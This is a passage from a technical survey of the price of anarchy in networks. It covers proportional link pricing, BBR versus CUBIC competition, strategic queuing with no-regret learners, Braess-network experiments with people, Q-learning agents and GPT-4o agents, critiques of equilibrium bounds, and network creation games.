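Badia, in *Impact of Transmission Cost on Age of Information at Nash Equilibrium*, found a similar effect when stations want fresh information and not just throughput. Each station tries to keep the average time since its last usable update short. The price of anarchy is unbounded, but with a transmission cost the best equilibrium comes close to the optimum as the cost rises.

### Paying for a share of a link

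The loss is much smaller under a rule that Frank Kelly proposed for dividing a link. Each user chooses how much to pay, and the link is divided in proportion to the payments. Economists know the same rule as a raffle. Kelly showed that it maximises the users' total utility if they take the price as given. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (2004), Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that users still get at least 3/4 of the maximum utility when they take into account how their own payments move the price.

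Let the link have capacity 1 and let P be the sum of the payments, which is the price of the whole link. A user with share x who pays slightly more gains (1 − x)/P of the link per extra unit of money, rather than 1/P, because its own payment raises the price. At equilibrium, the user's marginal value for capacity, multiplied by 1 − x, therefore equals P. Small users buy until their marginal value nearly equals the price, and large users stop while theirs is still higher.

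Now suppose each user values every unit of capacity equally, and the keenest user's value is 1 per unit. The optimum gives this user the whole link, for a total of 1. If it gets only x at equilibrium, the price is P = 1 − x. Every other user with a share values capacity at no less than P per unit, so the total value is at least

x + (1 − x)(1 − x)

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4. Users whose value per unit falls as they get more are no worse. Replacing each value curve by its tangent at the equilibrium leaves the equilibrium as it was, and can only raise the optimum because the tangent lies above the curve.

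In the worst case, one user values capacity at 1 per unit and many tiny users value it at 1/2 per unit. The large user pays 1/4 and takes half the link. Any more capacity would cost it more than 1 per unit, because buying more would raise the price of the half it already has. The formula is the same as for Pigou's two links, with the links' roles exchanged, so 3/4 appears in both places.

Two features of the rule explain the difference from the first example. The link never fails through overuse, because the shares always add up to the capacity, and a user who wants more has to pay more. Proportional division alone would not restrain users. A router that drops excess packets at random also divides its link roughly in proportion to what each user sends, but if sending is free, everybody sends as fast as possible. The bound treats payments as transfers of money, which are not losses. If users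 competed by wasting energy instead, as radio stations do, that energy would be a loss.

More senders make the free link worse, but the loss under Kelly's rule comes entirely from users large enough to affect the price, so it disappears when every user is small.

*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* shows that the guarantee of 3/4 also holds for whole networks if users pay separately for each link. In a paper on elastic supply with the same main title, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018) show that the loss is at most about 34% of the best surplus when links can carry more traffic at a rising cost instead of having a fixed capacity.

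### Selfish TCP senders

TCP, which carries much of the Internet's traffic, divides capacity without bidding. Each sender raises its rate gradually and cuts it sharply when packets are lost. Nothing forces a computer to follow these rules, and a sender that cuts back less would normally take capacity from the others.

In 2002, Akella, Seshan and colleagues asked in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* whether the Internet would remain stable if senders stopped cooperating. In their "TCP Game", each connection chooses how quickly to raise its sending rate and how far to cut it back, with the aim of maximising its own throughput. With the older form of TCP and simple first-come queues, the equilibria were reasonably efficient because an overly aggressive sender lost several packets at once and recovered slowly. Newer versions of TCP recovered from such losses more easily, which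 made the equilibria very inefficient. A simple rule for dropping packets at routers was enough to restore efficiency.

That analysis is now out of date, because since 2016 senders have chosen between quite different algorithms, not just different values for two settings.

### CUBIC against BBR

CUBIC, long the most common algorithm, increases the amount of data it has in transit until a packet is lost, then cuts it by 30%. It therefore tends to fill the queue at the slowest link on the path. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, estimates the capacity available to it and the delay of the path without queues, and its first version largely ignores losses. It keeps at most twice the product of these estimates in transit. Every ten seconds or so, it nearly stops sending for about 200 milliseconds to let the queue empty and measure the delay again.

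A census by Mishra, Sun and colleagues found that by 2019 BBR ran on 22% of the 20,000 most popular websites and carried an estimated 40% or more of Internet traffic. They expected some version of BBR to replace CUBIC. Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* by treating the choice between BBR and CUBIC as a game in which each website picks the algorithm that gives it more throughput.

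A few BBR flows among many CUBIC flows get far more than their fair share. When a BBR flow pauses to measure the delay, CUBIC's packets are still in the queue, so BBR overestimates the delay and keeps too much data in transit. But all the BBR flows at a link behave much like one large flow, whose total share depends mainly on the size of the queue, so the average BBR flow gets less as more flows use BBR. Once the average BBR flow gets no more than the average CUBIC flow, nobody gains by switching, and the mix is a Nash equilibrium. If BBR flows together take 40% of the link, for example, about 40% of flows use BBR at equilibrium.

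The predicted mix depends on the size of the router's buffer, the memory that holds the queue. The table gives this size in multiples of the data that fills the path when there is no queue. Its predictions come from solving the equations in the 2022 model. The two columns give the limits of the prediction, because CUBIC flows may all lose packets and cut back together, or do so one at a time.

| Buffer size | BBR flows at equilibrium, CUBIC cuts together | BBR flows at equilibrium, CUBIC cuts one at a time (many flows) |
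|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 41% | 60% |
| 10 | 34% | 55% |
| 20 | 31% | 53% |

Mishra and colleagues tested the prediction with 50 flows on links of 50 and 100 megabits per second, running every possible mix of the two algorithms ten times. The equilibria they found lay within the predicted range except in very deep buffers. Repeated runs gave slightly different equilibria, because near the equilibrium, switching algorithms changes a flow's throughput very little. When they mixed flows with different path delays, an equilibrium still existed, and the flows using CUBIC were always those with the shortest delays.

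Total throughput hardly falls in this game, since the link stays full with any mix, but delay is higher than it could be. In a test with ten flows, the average queueing delay stayed about the same until all ten used BBR, and then it dropped. All flows at a link share the same queue, so a website that switches alone changes its throughput but barely changes its delay, and has little reason to switch for a shorter queue.

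Dave Taht (2022) started a mailing-list discussion of the paper, in which Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers at Google, pointed out that the prediction concerns long transfers that have settled down, but much traffic consists of short ones, such as web pages.

The shares of long transfers may not settle down either. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, found that they often swing back and forth. If CUBIC has a lot of data in the queue when BBR measures the delay, BBR's estimate is too high, by 34% in one experiment. BBR then sends aggressively for ten seconds and CUBIC's share shrinks. When the queue empties fully at a later measurement, BBR's estimate falls to the true value and CUBIC's share grows until the cycle restarts. In tests with ten flows, BBR's excess share was largest when one to five of them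 used BBR, and the swings occurred in the same cases. Models that assume a steady state, including the 2022 one, predicted the shares less accurately than a simulation over time. An equilibrium mix can still exist for shares averaged over minutes, but at any given moment one group may be far ahead.

Measurements since 2019 do not show BBR taking over. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, found that its share of the top 20,000 websites had shrunk since the earlier census. BBR and CUBIC were about equally common on the 8% of sites that answered over QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP. But *CCAnalyzer* (2024) found that Akamai, a large content delivery company, had mostly moved to BBR, while facebook.com used CUBIC. These figures are consistent with a lasting mix of algorithms, but they do not confirm that throughput drives the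 choice, because websites choose their software for many reasons.

The game also changes with each new version of BBR. *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* (2025) found that BBR coexisted with CUBIC in experiments on a home network. *BBRv3 in the public Internet* (Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues, 2024) tested the third version with explicit congestion notification, which lets routers mark packets instead of dropping them. One BBR flow took more than 99% of the bandwidth against five CUBIC flows, when a fair share would have been 17%. Such results depend heavily on how operators configure their routers. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for testing new algorithms against existing ones more systematically and reports problems with recent deployments of L4S, a standard for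 keeping queues short.

### Queues that resend their packets

The games so far start afresh in every round, but a packet that fails to get through stays in the system and adds to later congestion. *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) models this. In each time step, every queue receives a new packet with a fixed probability (its arrival rate), and every queue that has packets sends one to a server of its choice. Each server attempts at most one packet per step, succeeds with a fixed probability (its service rate), and returns all unprocessed packets to their queues. The queues are no-regret learners, measured against always choosing the best single server.

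The system is stable if the expected backlog stays bounded. A planner can keep it stable if, for every k, the k fastest servers together have more capacity than the k busiest queues need. The equivalent of the price of anarchy is the factor by which capacity must exceed this requirement to keep the system stable when the queues act selfishly. This measure resembles the comparison of selfish routing with an optimal routing of twice the traffic.

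If servers choose at random among packets that arrive together, no constant factor of extra capacity is always enough to stop backlogs from growing. Many queues with little traffic can crowd the fastest servers and prevent a busy queue from clearing its packets. In some systems with n queues, the backlog grows even when capacity exceeds what a planner would need by a factor of order n^(1/3).

If servers always take the oldest packet, a factor of 2 is enough. Consider a server and a queue with very old packets. If old packets reach the server in at least half of the steps, the server spends at least half of its capacity on them. Otherwise, the queue would have had priority there in more than half of the steps, and because it has no regret, it must have cleared at least as many packets elsewhere as it would have there. In both cases the old backlog shrinks at least half as fast as the server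 could clear it.

Total capacity below twice the arrival rate does not, in general, guarantee that queues with no regret stay stable. Suppose ten queues each receive 0.11 packets per step and share one server that always succeeds and nine that succeed 9% of the time. If every queue uses the perfect server, each clears 0.10 packets per step on average. A queue that switched to a slow server would clear only 0.09, so no queue has any regret. But 1.1 packets arrive per step and only 1 leaves, so the queues keep growing even though total capacity is 1.81. With more queues and servers in the same pattern, total capacity approaches twice the arrival rate and the queues still grow.

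### Patient queues

A no-regret queue chooses servers by their success rate under current conditions, without accounting for how its choice affects later conditions. Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems*, give an example with two queues, each with an arrival rate of 0.51, and two servers with rates of 1 and 0.49. Both queues send packets to the fast server, where each clears about 0.50 packets per step, so both backlogs grow.

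If one of them sends one packet in twenty to the slow server, then while both have backlogs they clear 1 + 0.05 × 0.49 = 1.0245 packets per step, more than the 1.02 that arrive. The queue that made the change also benefits, because its packets grow older and so have priority when it returns to the fast server. But measured by regret, that queue would have done better by always using the fast server, so a no-regret algorithm tends to abandon the policy that would have kept the queue stable.

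If each queue instead picks a fixed random policy that minimises the long-run growth of its own backlog, every Nash equilibrium is stable with a capacity factor of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The bound is tight for n equal queues that each choose one of n equal servers at random. About 1/e of the servers then receive nothing in a given step, as in polite random access. The other 63% can each process one packet even if they receive several, whereas a radio collision destroys them all, and this gives the factor of 1/0.63, or about 1.58. Optimising for the long run does not help if servers choose packets at random, because a queue that has waited longer then has no priority.

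### Servers with a small buffer

The oldest-first rule is unnecessary if each server can store one packet. Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers*, showed that three times the total arrival rate is then enough capacity for no-regret queues, provided that every queue's arrival rate is below 1/2. They also showed that the factor cannot be below 2. The buffer also lets a queue combine slow servers. Without buffers, a queue with an arrival rate of 1/2 cannot keep up using any number of servers with a rate of 1/3, because it can use only one at a time. With buffers, two such servers are enough if the queue alternates between them, since each then has two chances to finish a packet before its next one arrives.

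Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, found that the exact factor is 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the highest arrival rate of any queue. A queue whose backlog keeps growing must be clearing fewer than λ packets per step. If that queue has no regret, no server can have had a free buffer in more than about a share λ of the steps, since the queue would have done better by always sending there. Every server is therefore busy at least 1 − λ of the time, so the servers together use at least that share of their capacity. If the capacity they use exceeds the total arrival rate, the backlog shrinks.

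The factor is 2 for queues with an arrival rate of 1/2, 1.11 for a rate of 0.1 and close to 1 for many small queues. Many small senders were the worst case on the link in the first example, but they do little harm here because a packet that arrives at a full buffer goes back to its queue without using any of the server's capacity.

A queue that learns can clear fewer packets than the best policy even when it has no competitors. With two servers of rate 1/3, a queue that alternates between them can clear 5/9 of a packet per step, the most any policy can achieve. No-regret learning guarantees only 1/2, which is 10% less. Palma Foster and Tardos prove that, for any set of servers, a no-regret queue clears at least 77% as many packets as the best policy.

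## Repeated routing by people, learning programs and language models

A bound on the price of anarchy limits the loss at an equilibrium, but players may never reach an equilibrium. Researchers have tested whether people, simple learning programs and language models do so on Braess's network, where selfish travellers at equilibrium all take a shortcut that leaves everybody worse off.

### Eighteen drivers and a bridge

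In an experiment that Amnon Rapoport and colleagues published in 2009, 18 people chose routes from O to D for 40 rounds on each of two networks. The first network had one route through L and another through R. Each route had a segment whose cost in points was ten times the number of drivers on it, and a segment with a fixed cost of 210. The second network added a free bridge from L to R, so a driver could use both congestible segments and avoid both fixed-cost ones.

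Without the bridge, nine drivers take each route at equilibrium, and each driver's cost is 10 × 9 + 210 = 300 points. With the bridge, a driver on a side route can swap a segment that costs 210 for one that costs at most 180, which saves at least 30 points whatever the others do. At the only equilibrium, all 18 drivers take the bridge, and each has a cost of 180 + 180 = 360. A planner could reduce the average cost to 298 by sending two drivers over the bridge and eight along each side route, so the price of anarchy in this network is 360/298 = 1.21.

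*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) reports the average choices from the 2009 experiment. Without the bridge, the subjects split almost exactly in half. With it, an average of 14.8 of the 18 took the bridge, and play moved towards the equilibrium over the rounds. If every round had matched these averages, the average cost would have been about 337, so the bridge raised it by more than half of the 60 points that theory predicts. It made no difference which network the subjects saw first.

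This is good evidence that Braess's paradox occurs with real people, but the network is an easy test of the theory. The bridge is always the best choice, so drivers can find the equilibrium without working out what the others will do.

### Learning programs that leave the equilibrium

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards of its own actions. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) had 100 Q-learning agents travel through Braess's network 100,000 times. In their version, each agent has a delay of 2 at the equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum.

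Each agent stores an estimate of the delay on each of the three routes. It takes the route with the lowest estimate, except on 1% of trips, when it picks a route at random. After each trip, it moves its estimate for that route part of the way towards the delay it experienced. The learning rate is the fraction of the way it moves, from 0 (ignore the new delay) to 1 (replace the old estimate with the new delay).

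The agents' average delay repeatedly dropped towards the optimum and then crept back up, rather than settling at the equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues compare this pattern to Edgeworth cycles, in which rival sellers repeatedly undercut one another until one raises its price sharply. The agents' delays cycle because each agent updates only its estimate for the route it takes, so its other estimates go out of date. When all agents use the shortcut, the side routes are no slower, and a small fluctuation can make an old estimate for a side route look better. As agents leave the shortcut, delays fall for everybody. Agents then discover through random trials that the shortcut is faster again, and they drift back.

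Averaged over time, the agents did better when cycling than at the equilibrium. The best learning rates were between about 0.6 and 0.8, which produced short cycles. When agents updated their estimates as quickly for the routes they had not taken as for the one they had, the cycles disappeared and play went to the equilibrium, so better information made the group worse off.

The agents do better than the equilibrium only because they pass up chances to reduce their own delay. At the optimum, half the travellers use each side route, and a traveller who switched alone to the shortcut would have a delay of about 1 instead of 1.5. No-regret players, who on average do no worse than the best fixed route would have done, would not keep passing up that gain.

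The designers of the agents face the same problem when they choose the agents' settings. If all the others use a learning rate of 0.6, a single designer does best with a rate of about 0.01, because slow averaging copes better with the noise that fast learners create. If all the others learn slowly, a designer does best with a fast learner, because it can follow the cycles. There is therefore no equilibrium in which all designers use the same rate. The same holds for the share of random trials, and each designer also gains by using any information about other routes. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that designers who choose for themselves would end up with a mixture of settings and little or no gain over the equilibrium of the routing game. They infer this from what one deviating designer would gain, rather than from a simulation in which all the designers adapt.

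### Steering learners with recommendations

A navigation service might try to keep such agents near the optimum. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) models a service that sends each Q-learning agent a signal before every trip. The signals have no fixed meaning. Each agent keeps separate estimates for each signal, learns how to respond to it, and can choose any route.

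The recommender knows all the agents' estimates and influences routing by choosing which set an agent uses next. If an agent currently prefers a side route under one signal and the shortcut under another, the recommender can send the first signal to steer it towards the side route. It can also choose signals so that the agent's updates make the shortcut look worse than it is. A signal that never changes has no effect, because the agent then always uses the same estimates.

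In simulations with 100 to 900 agents, these recommendations produced lower delays than no recommendations at every population size. Random signals did worse than no recommendations. The tests used between 3 and 93 signals, and the recommender did better with more of them because at least one was then more likely to lead an agent to the desired route.

This method requires travellers to accept much larger slowdowns than the navigation apps in the earlier section, which relied on drivers taking routes about 1% slower than the fastest. Near the optimum of Braess's network, every traveller's route is about 50% slower than the shortcut. The agents stay on these routes because their estimates are wrong and because the experiment gradually phases out the random trials that could correct them. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that recommendations can't steer no-regret learners in this way, and they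 cite a proof that, for fluid traffic, advice cannot create any correlated equilibrium beyond the ordinary equilibria. The method therefore exploits a weakness of one kind of learner, and it needs access to each learner's internal estimates.

### Language models and the history of the game

Goodyear and colleagues gave Rapoport's two networks to 18 copies of GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The agents played 40 rounds with the same costs. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each prompt has to contain the history of the game. The experiment compared eight ways of writing it, which combined three choices:

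- The history was either a full transcript, including the agent's own earlier replies, or a short summary of past rounds.
- It gave either the agent's payoff in each round (400 points minus its cost) or its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route.
- It listed either only the agent's own choices or also the number of agents on each route.

On the network without the bridge, agents with summaries put about 40% of the group on the less crowded route, compared with 50% at equilibrium. Eighteen players choosing by coin toss would average 41%, so the agents balanced the routes about as well as chance would. Agents with full transcripts put only about 15% on the less crowded route. A split of 15 to 3 gives an average cost of 340, which is 40 more than an even split, so this herding raised the average cost by about two thirds as much as the bridge does at equilibrium.

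One example history in the paper illustrates herding. In the first round, 13 agents took the route through R. In the second, 17 took the route through L, and in the third, 14 took the route through R. In both the second and third rounds, most agents left the crowded route at the same time and crowded the other one.

The table gives the average number of agents, out of 18, who took the bridge on the second network. At equilibrium all 18 take it, and the people in the 2009 experiment averaged 14.8.

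| History in the prompt | Own choices only | Everybody's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript with payoffs | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Transcript with regrets | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| Summary with payoffs | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| Summary with regrets | 17.7 | 17.4 |

Summaries, regrets and less information about others each brought play closer to the equilibrium. Regrets helped because, on this network, an agent on the bridge always has a regret of 0 and an agent on a side route always has a regret of at least 30, so the feedback practically reveals that the bridge is the best choice. Goodyear and colleagues report anecdotally, from reading the agents' replies, that agents with transcripts seemed to react mostly to the last round, and that those who saw everybody's choices sometimes seemed to follow the crowd.

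On the network with the bridge, agents with summaries were closer to the equilibrium but generally earned less than agents with transcripts, because more of them took the bridge. Agents whose summaries gave payoffs and their own choices came nearest to the human average. Those whose summaries gave regrets overshot it, so the agents closest to the equilibrium were not the best stand-ins for people.

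The experiment used a single model, long since overtaken by newer ones, and current models may well depend less on the format of the history. The more lasting finding is that, with the same model and game, the average number on the bridge ranged from under 5 to almost 18 depending only on how the prompt presented the history. Results about how language models play a routing game are therefore hard to interpret without the prompt.

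### Worst cases that learners avoid

In July 2026, Georgios Piliouras and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a broad criticism of the theory, *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. Their first argument concerns the games that prove the bounds tight, such as the three-player game with a ratio of 5/2. In that game's bad equilibrium, every player takes a long route with a delay of 5, and no player gains by switching alone to the short route.

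Suppose instead that each player takes the short route with probability q. A player then expects a delay of 5 + q on the long route and 5 − 3q on the short one. The two are equal only at q = 0. If the others take the short route 1% of the time, its expected delay is lower by 0.04. As players respond, q grows and so does the difference, until everybody takes the short route and has a delay of 2.

The game's potential, which falls whenever a player moves to a faster route, also shows this instability. It is 12 at the bad equilibrium and still 12 after one player switches to the short route, then 10 after two and 6 after all three. The potential is therefore highest at the bad equilibrium, and learners who keep reducing it move away. In the four-connection network with the same ratio, the bad equilibrium resembles a saddle point, where the potential falls in some directions and rises in others.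 Learners can slow down near it for a long time before reaching the optimum.

Giving players a reason to stay in the bad equilibrium makes it stable but does not make it likely. Suppose each short route has an extra fixed delay of 0.1 that no other route shares. The bad equilibrium now has a ratio of 15/6.3, or 2.38, and a player who switches to the short route alone increases their delay by 0.1. If all players start with the same q, however, they return to the bad equilibrium only if q is below 1/40. If q is higher, they learn to take the short routes.

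Hill and colleagues quantified this trade-off with the linear program described earlier, whose bound falls as players' preference for their equilibrium routes becomes stronger. In the modified game, the total loss from switching is 0.3, or 2% of the total delay, and the smoothness bound for that margin is 2.43. For eight players and cubic latency functions, they found that the bound fell both without tolls and with three kinds of toll, including marginal-cost tolls. An operator can use the same tolls without knowing how strong the preferences are. Hill and colleagues conclude that worst-case equilibria are probably rare because they need fine-tuned costs, and that players could escape them by randomising between equally good routes. They have not shown that their bound is the lowest possible for each margin.

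Both criticisms apply to the large ratios that arise when players send whole connections, but the smaller losses in Braess's network remain. In the 2009 experiment, a driver who left the bridge at equilibrium would have lost 30 points, and people moved towards that equilibrium. With fluid traffic, users in Pigou's and Braess's networks are also indifferent at equilibrium, but the equilibrium minimises the potential, so small adjustments lead towards it. A loss of a fifth or a third can therefore persist under learning, while a ratio close to 2.5 arises only from an unlikely starting point.

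### Delays that start below zero

The 5/2 bound assumes latency functions ax + b with nonnegative a and b. Piliouras and colleagues object that a sensible delay can have a negative b. Suppose a machine takes 1 second per job and needs 1 second to set up between jobs. If x jobs share the machine, the delay is 2x − 1 seconds. This is positive for one or more jobs, although the formula gives −1 for zero jobs.

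The sign of b matters because a second user can at most double the first user's delay when b is at least 0. With 2x − 1, the second user triples it, and a steeper line with a more negative b can make the factor arbitrarily large.

The bound then fails even for two players with two strategies each. Suppose each player's delay is 1 if the first chooses B and the second A, w if they choose the other way round, and w + 1 if they choose the same strategy. Both outcomes in which the players choose different strategies are equilibria, because a player who switches alone has a delay of w + 1. The total delays in these two equilibria differ by a factor of w, so the price of anarchy is w, which can be arbitrarily large. Four resources with straight-line delay functions are enough to produce these values. Two of them, for example, can have a delay of 0.5 for one user and w + 0.5 for two.

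In this game, learners that start from random points reach the good equilibrium often enough that their average cost is at most twice the optimum. Subtracting a constant close to 1 from every cost does not change how they behave, but it brings the optimum close to 0, so the ratio of average cost to optimum grows without limit as the constant approaches 1. Weighting equilibria by how often learners reach them therefore does not solve the earlier problem of adding constants to costs.

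The objection matters most to network engineers when they derive latency functions from data. The M/M/1 delay curve, 1/(u − x), bends upwards as traffic approaches the capacity u, and a line tangent to it has a negative intercept wherever the link is more than half full. Engineers who fit lines to measurements from busy links will therefore often get functions that the 5/2 bound does not cover. The theorem is still correct, because its assumption about b is explicit, but it is a mistake to quote 5/2 for every delay that "rises in a straight line".

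### Learning too fast

The third argument is about fluid traffic, where equilibria are easiest to defend. If two identical links each have a delay of x to the power p, where x is the link's share of the traffic, the only equilibrium splits the traffic equally. This split is also optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1.

Suppose multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm, now splits the traffic among the links. In each round, the algorithm multiplies each link's share by a factor that shrinks as the link's delay grows, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The step size determines how strongly the shares respond to delay. In the numbers below, a delay of 1 is the delay on a link that carries all the traffic.

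With p = 1 and a step size of 10, if the first link has 60% of the traffic in one round, it has 17%, 99% and 1% in the next three. After that, nearly all the traffic switches links together in every round, so the total delay is almost 1, compared with 1/2 for an even split. For higher p, an even split has a total delay of only (1/2)^p, so the ratio of the actual delay to the optimum approaches 2^p as the step size grows.

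| Power p | Step size above which the traffic oscillates | Largest loss from oscillation | Largest loss at equilibrium in any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 2.15 |

The last column grows only in proportion to p / ln p, so the gap widens quickly. The oscillation is easy to miss in averages because, over time, each link carries half the traffic and the two links have equal average delays, as they do at the equilibrium.

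Piliouras and colleagues also describe chaos, but in a different example with two unequal links and gradient descent as the learning rule. The equilibrium puts 74% of the traffic on one link, but the simulated traffic keeps overshooting this value and never settles into a repeating pattern. The factor of 2 to the power p comes from the regular two-step oscillation, so it does not measure the inefficiency caused by chaos.

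### The dispute over step sizes

The extension theorem carries the smoothness bounds over to no-regret players, and the users in the oscillating traffic are not no-regret players. When all the traffic switches links in every round, each user has a delay of about 1, while a user who stayed on one link would average 1/2. Each user's regret therefore stays at about 1/2 per round, so the oscillation does not contradict the theorem. The dispute is about whether real learners would meet the no-regret condition.

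No-regret guarantees for multiplicative weights require a step size that is small compared with the largest possible delay. If delay grows with the number of travellers N to the power p, the effective step size is roughly the learning rate times N to the power p. With 100 travellers and a learning rate of 0.01, this is 1 when p = 1, which is stable, and 100 when p = 2, far above the stability limit of 4. Piliouras and colleagues argue that independent, selfish travellers do not know N and p well enough to choose a safe learning rate, and instead react to the delays they experience.

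A learner can avoid much of this difficulty by dividing each delay by the largest one it has seen. Once it has seen the delay of a completely full link, its step size equals its learning rate. The limit on the step size in this example is never below 4, so any ordinary learning rate is safe. Goodyear and colleagues ran multiplicative weights with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.75. On the two-route network, its regret was about as low as that of their best-prompted language models.

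Scaling, however, makes learners respond very little to ordinary delays. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 5% per round for p = 1, by 2.5% for p = 4 and by only 0.1% for p = 10. The critics make the same point about the falling learning rates that many no-regret algorithms require. They calculate that the number of rounds needed for a fixed relative accuracy grows at least in proportion to m to the power 2p, where m is the number of routes.

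For ten routes and p = 4, this is on the order of 100 million rounds. The guarantee is therefore useless for commuters who choose once a day. A program that adjusts its routes every millisecond would finish in a little over a day, if traffic stayed the same for that long. The criticism is strongest for steep delays that change often, and weak for nearly straight-line delays, where learners with scaled steps settle within dozens of rounds.

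### Low regret and poor choices

Players can meet the no-regret condition while choosing strictly dominated strategies, meaning ones that are worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in some congestion games with straight-line delays, every player can do this in every round while regret vanishes quickly. Regret compares a player's history with one fixed strategy, so a player can alternate between two bad strategies in step with the others. Each choice is then worse than some alternative in that round, but no single alternative does better over the whole sequence.

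This proof uses specially constructed learning algorithms, so its result does not predict what ordinary learners do. It shows that low regret alone does not guarantee sensible play. The extension theorem still limits the average total delay of low-regret players to 5/2 times the optimum if the delays have no negative coefficients.

A total delay within the bound does not prove that the players are choosing sensibly either. Suppose the two computers from the first section both use the same link. The total delay is 4, which is twice the optimum and within the bound of 5/2 times the optimum. Yet each computer could guarantee itself an expected delay of 1.5, instead of 2, by tossing a coin to choose its link, whatever the other one did.

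A guarantee about averages does not make the next round predictable. In one family of games with six players and two strategies each, play can be chaotic even though the players' regret vanishes and their strategies average out to a Nash equilibrium. The chaos requires exactly symmetric starting points. From slightly asymmetric ones, simulated play left the chaotic pattern and fell into one of several separate cycles, and tiny differences at the start determined which one.

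## Building links and paying for them

In the games so far, the network already existed and the players chose only how to use it. On the Internet, in peer-to-peer systems and in social networks, the participants also decide which links exist. A link that one participant pays for may shorten the paths of many others, so participants who consider only their own costs may build too few links, too many, or the wrong ones.

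### Buying links to shorten distances

Alex Fabrikant and colleagues introduced the network creation game in 2003. Each of n nodes can buy links to any other nodes at a price of α per link, and all nodes can use a link in both directions, whoever paid for it. A node's cost is the amount it spends on links plus the sum of its distances to all the other nodes, where distance is the number of links on the shortest path. A node that can't reach some other node has an infinite cost, so every equilibrium network connects all the nodes.

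In a star of ten nodes, one central node has a link to each of the other nine. At a link price of 4, the nine links cost 36. The centre's distances to the other nodes add up to 9, and each outer node's add up to 17, since one is 1 and eight are 2. The total for links and distances is 36 + 9 + 9 × 17 = 198. A complete network, in which every pair has a link, needs 45 links, which cost 180. Each node is then at distance 1 from the other nine, so the distances add up to 90 and the total is 270.

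Two linked nodes contribute 2 to the total distance, and two unlinked nodes contribute at least 4. Once every pair is within distance 2, each additional link therefore costs α and saves 2. If α is above 2, the optimum is the star, which connects all nodes with the fewest possible links and keeps every unlinked pair at distance 2. If α is below 2, the optimum is the complete network.

The star is also an equilibrium when α is at least 1, because each extra link brings an outer node only one step closer to one other node. The price of stability is therefore 1 when α is at least 2. When α is between 1 and 2, the star is an equilibrium but not the optimum, and the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. When α is below 1, any missing link is worth buying, so the complete network is the only equilibrium.

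Worse equilibria exist at higher prices. Suppose five hubs form a ring, and each hub buys a link to the next hub and a link to its own outer node. With ten nodes and α = 7, the links cost 70 and the distances add up to 210, for a total of 280. The star would cost 225, so the ratio is 1.24. A hub that drops its link in the ring saves 7 but adds 8 to its distances. An outer node that buys the most useful extra link pays 7 and reduces its distances by 6. No other change helps, so the network is an equilibrium.

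As explained earlier, smoothness arguments don't work for games like this one, so the proofs use the equilibrium condition directly, by considering which links a node could have bought and why it didn't.

### Why equilibrium trees cost little more than the star

A tree is a connected network without cycles. It has n − 1 links, the same number as the star, so it can cost more than the star only if its distances are longer. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that an equilibrium tree costs less than five times the optimum.

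Every tree has a central node from which no branch contains more than half of the nodes. Suppose a node x is h links from this centre. If x bought a link to the centre, it would get h − 1 steps closer to every node outside its own branch, of which there are at least n/2. At an equilibrium x has no reason to buy the link, so (h − 1)n/2 is at most α, and h is at most 1 + 2α/n.

Any two nodes are therefore at most 2 + 4α/n links apart. The links cost α(n − 1), and the n(n − 1) distances add up to at most 2n(n − 1) + 4α(n − 1), so the total cost is at most

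5α(n − 1) + 2n(n − 1)

The star costs α(n − 1) + 2(n − 1)², and the ratio of the two is always below 5. Bilò and Lenzner later lowered this bound in *On the Tree Conjecture for the Network Creation Game* (2017).

### Networks with cycles

Equilibrium networks with cycles are harder to analyse than trees, because their nodes may have bought too many links as well as the wrong ones. Most results use a bound from *The Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games* (Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2012). If some node in an equilibrium network is at most d links from every other node, the network costs at most d + 1 times the optimum.

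To see why, take a tree of shortest paths from v to all the other nodes. Any other node could drop all the links it bought outside this tree and buy one link to v. Its distances would then add up to at most n − 1 more than v's own distances, which add up to some total D. No node gains from this change at an equilibrium, so the new costs are an upper limit on the present ones. Summed over all nodes, they come to at most

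2α(n − 1) + nD + (n − 1)²

D is at most d(n − 1), and the star costs at least α(n − 1) + n(n − 1). The links therefore contribute a factor of at most 2 and the distances a factor of at most d + 1.

The remaining step is to show that distances in equilibrium networks are short. When links are cheap, each node has many others close by. If at least half of all nodes are more than two links away from a node u, then a shortest path from u to each of them passes through some node exactly two links away. At most α of these paths can pass through any one such node, because otherwise u would buy a link to it. So more than n/(2α) nodes lie exactly two links from u.

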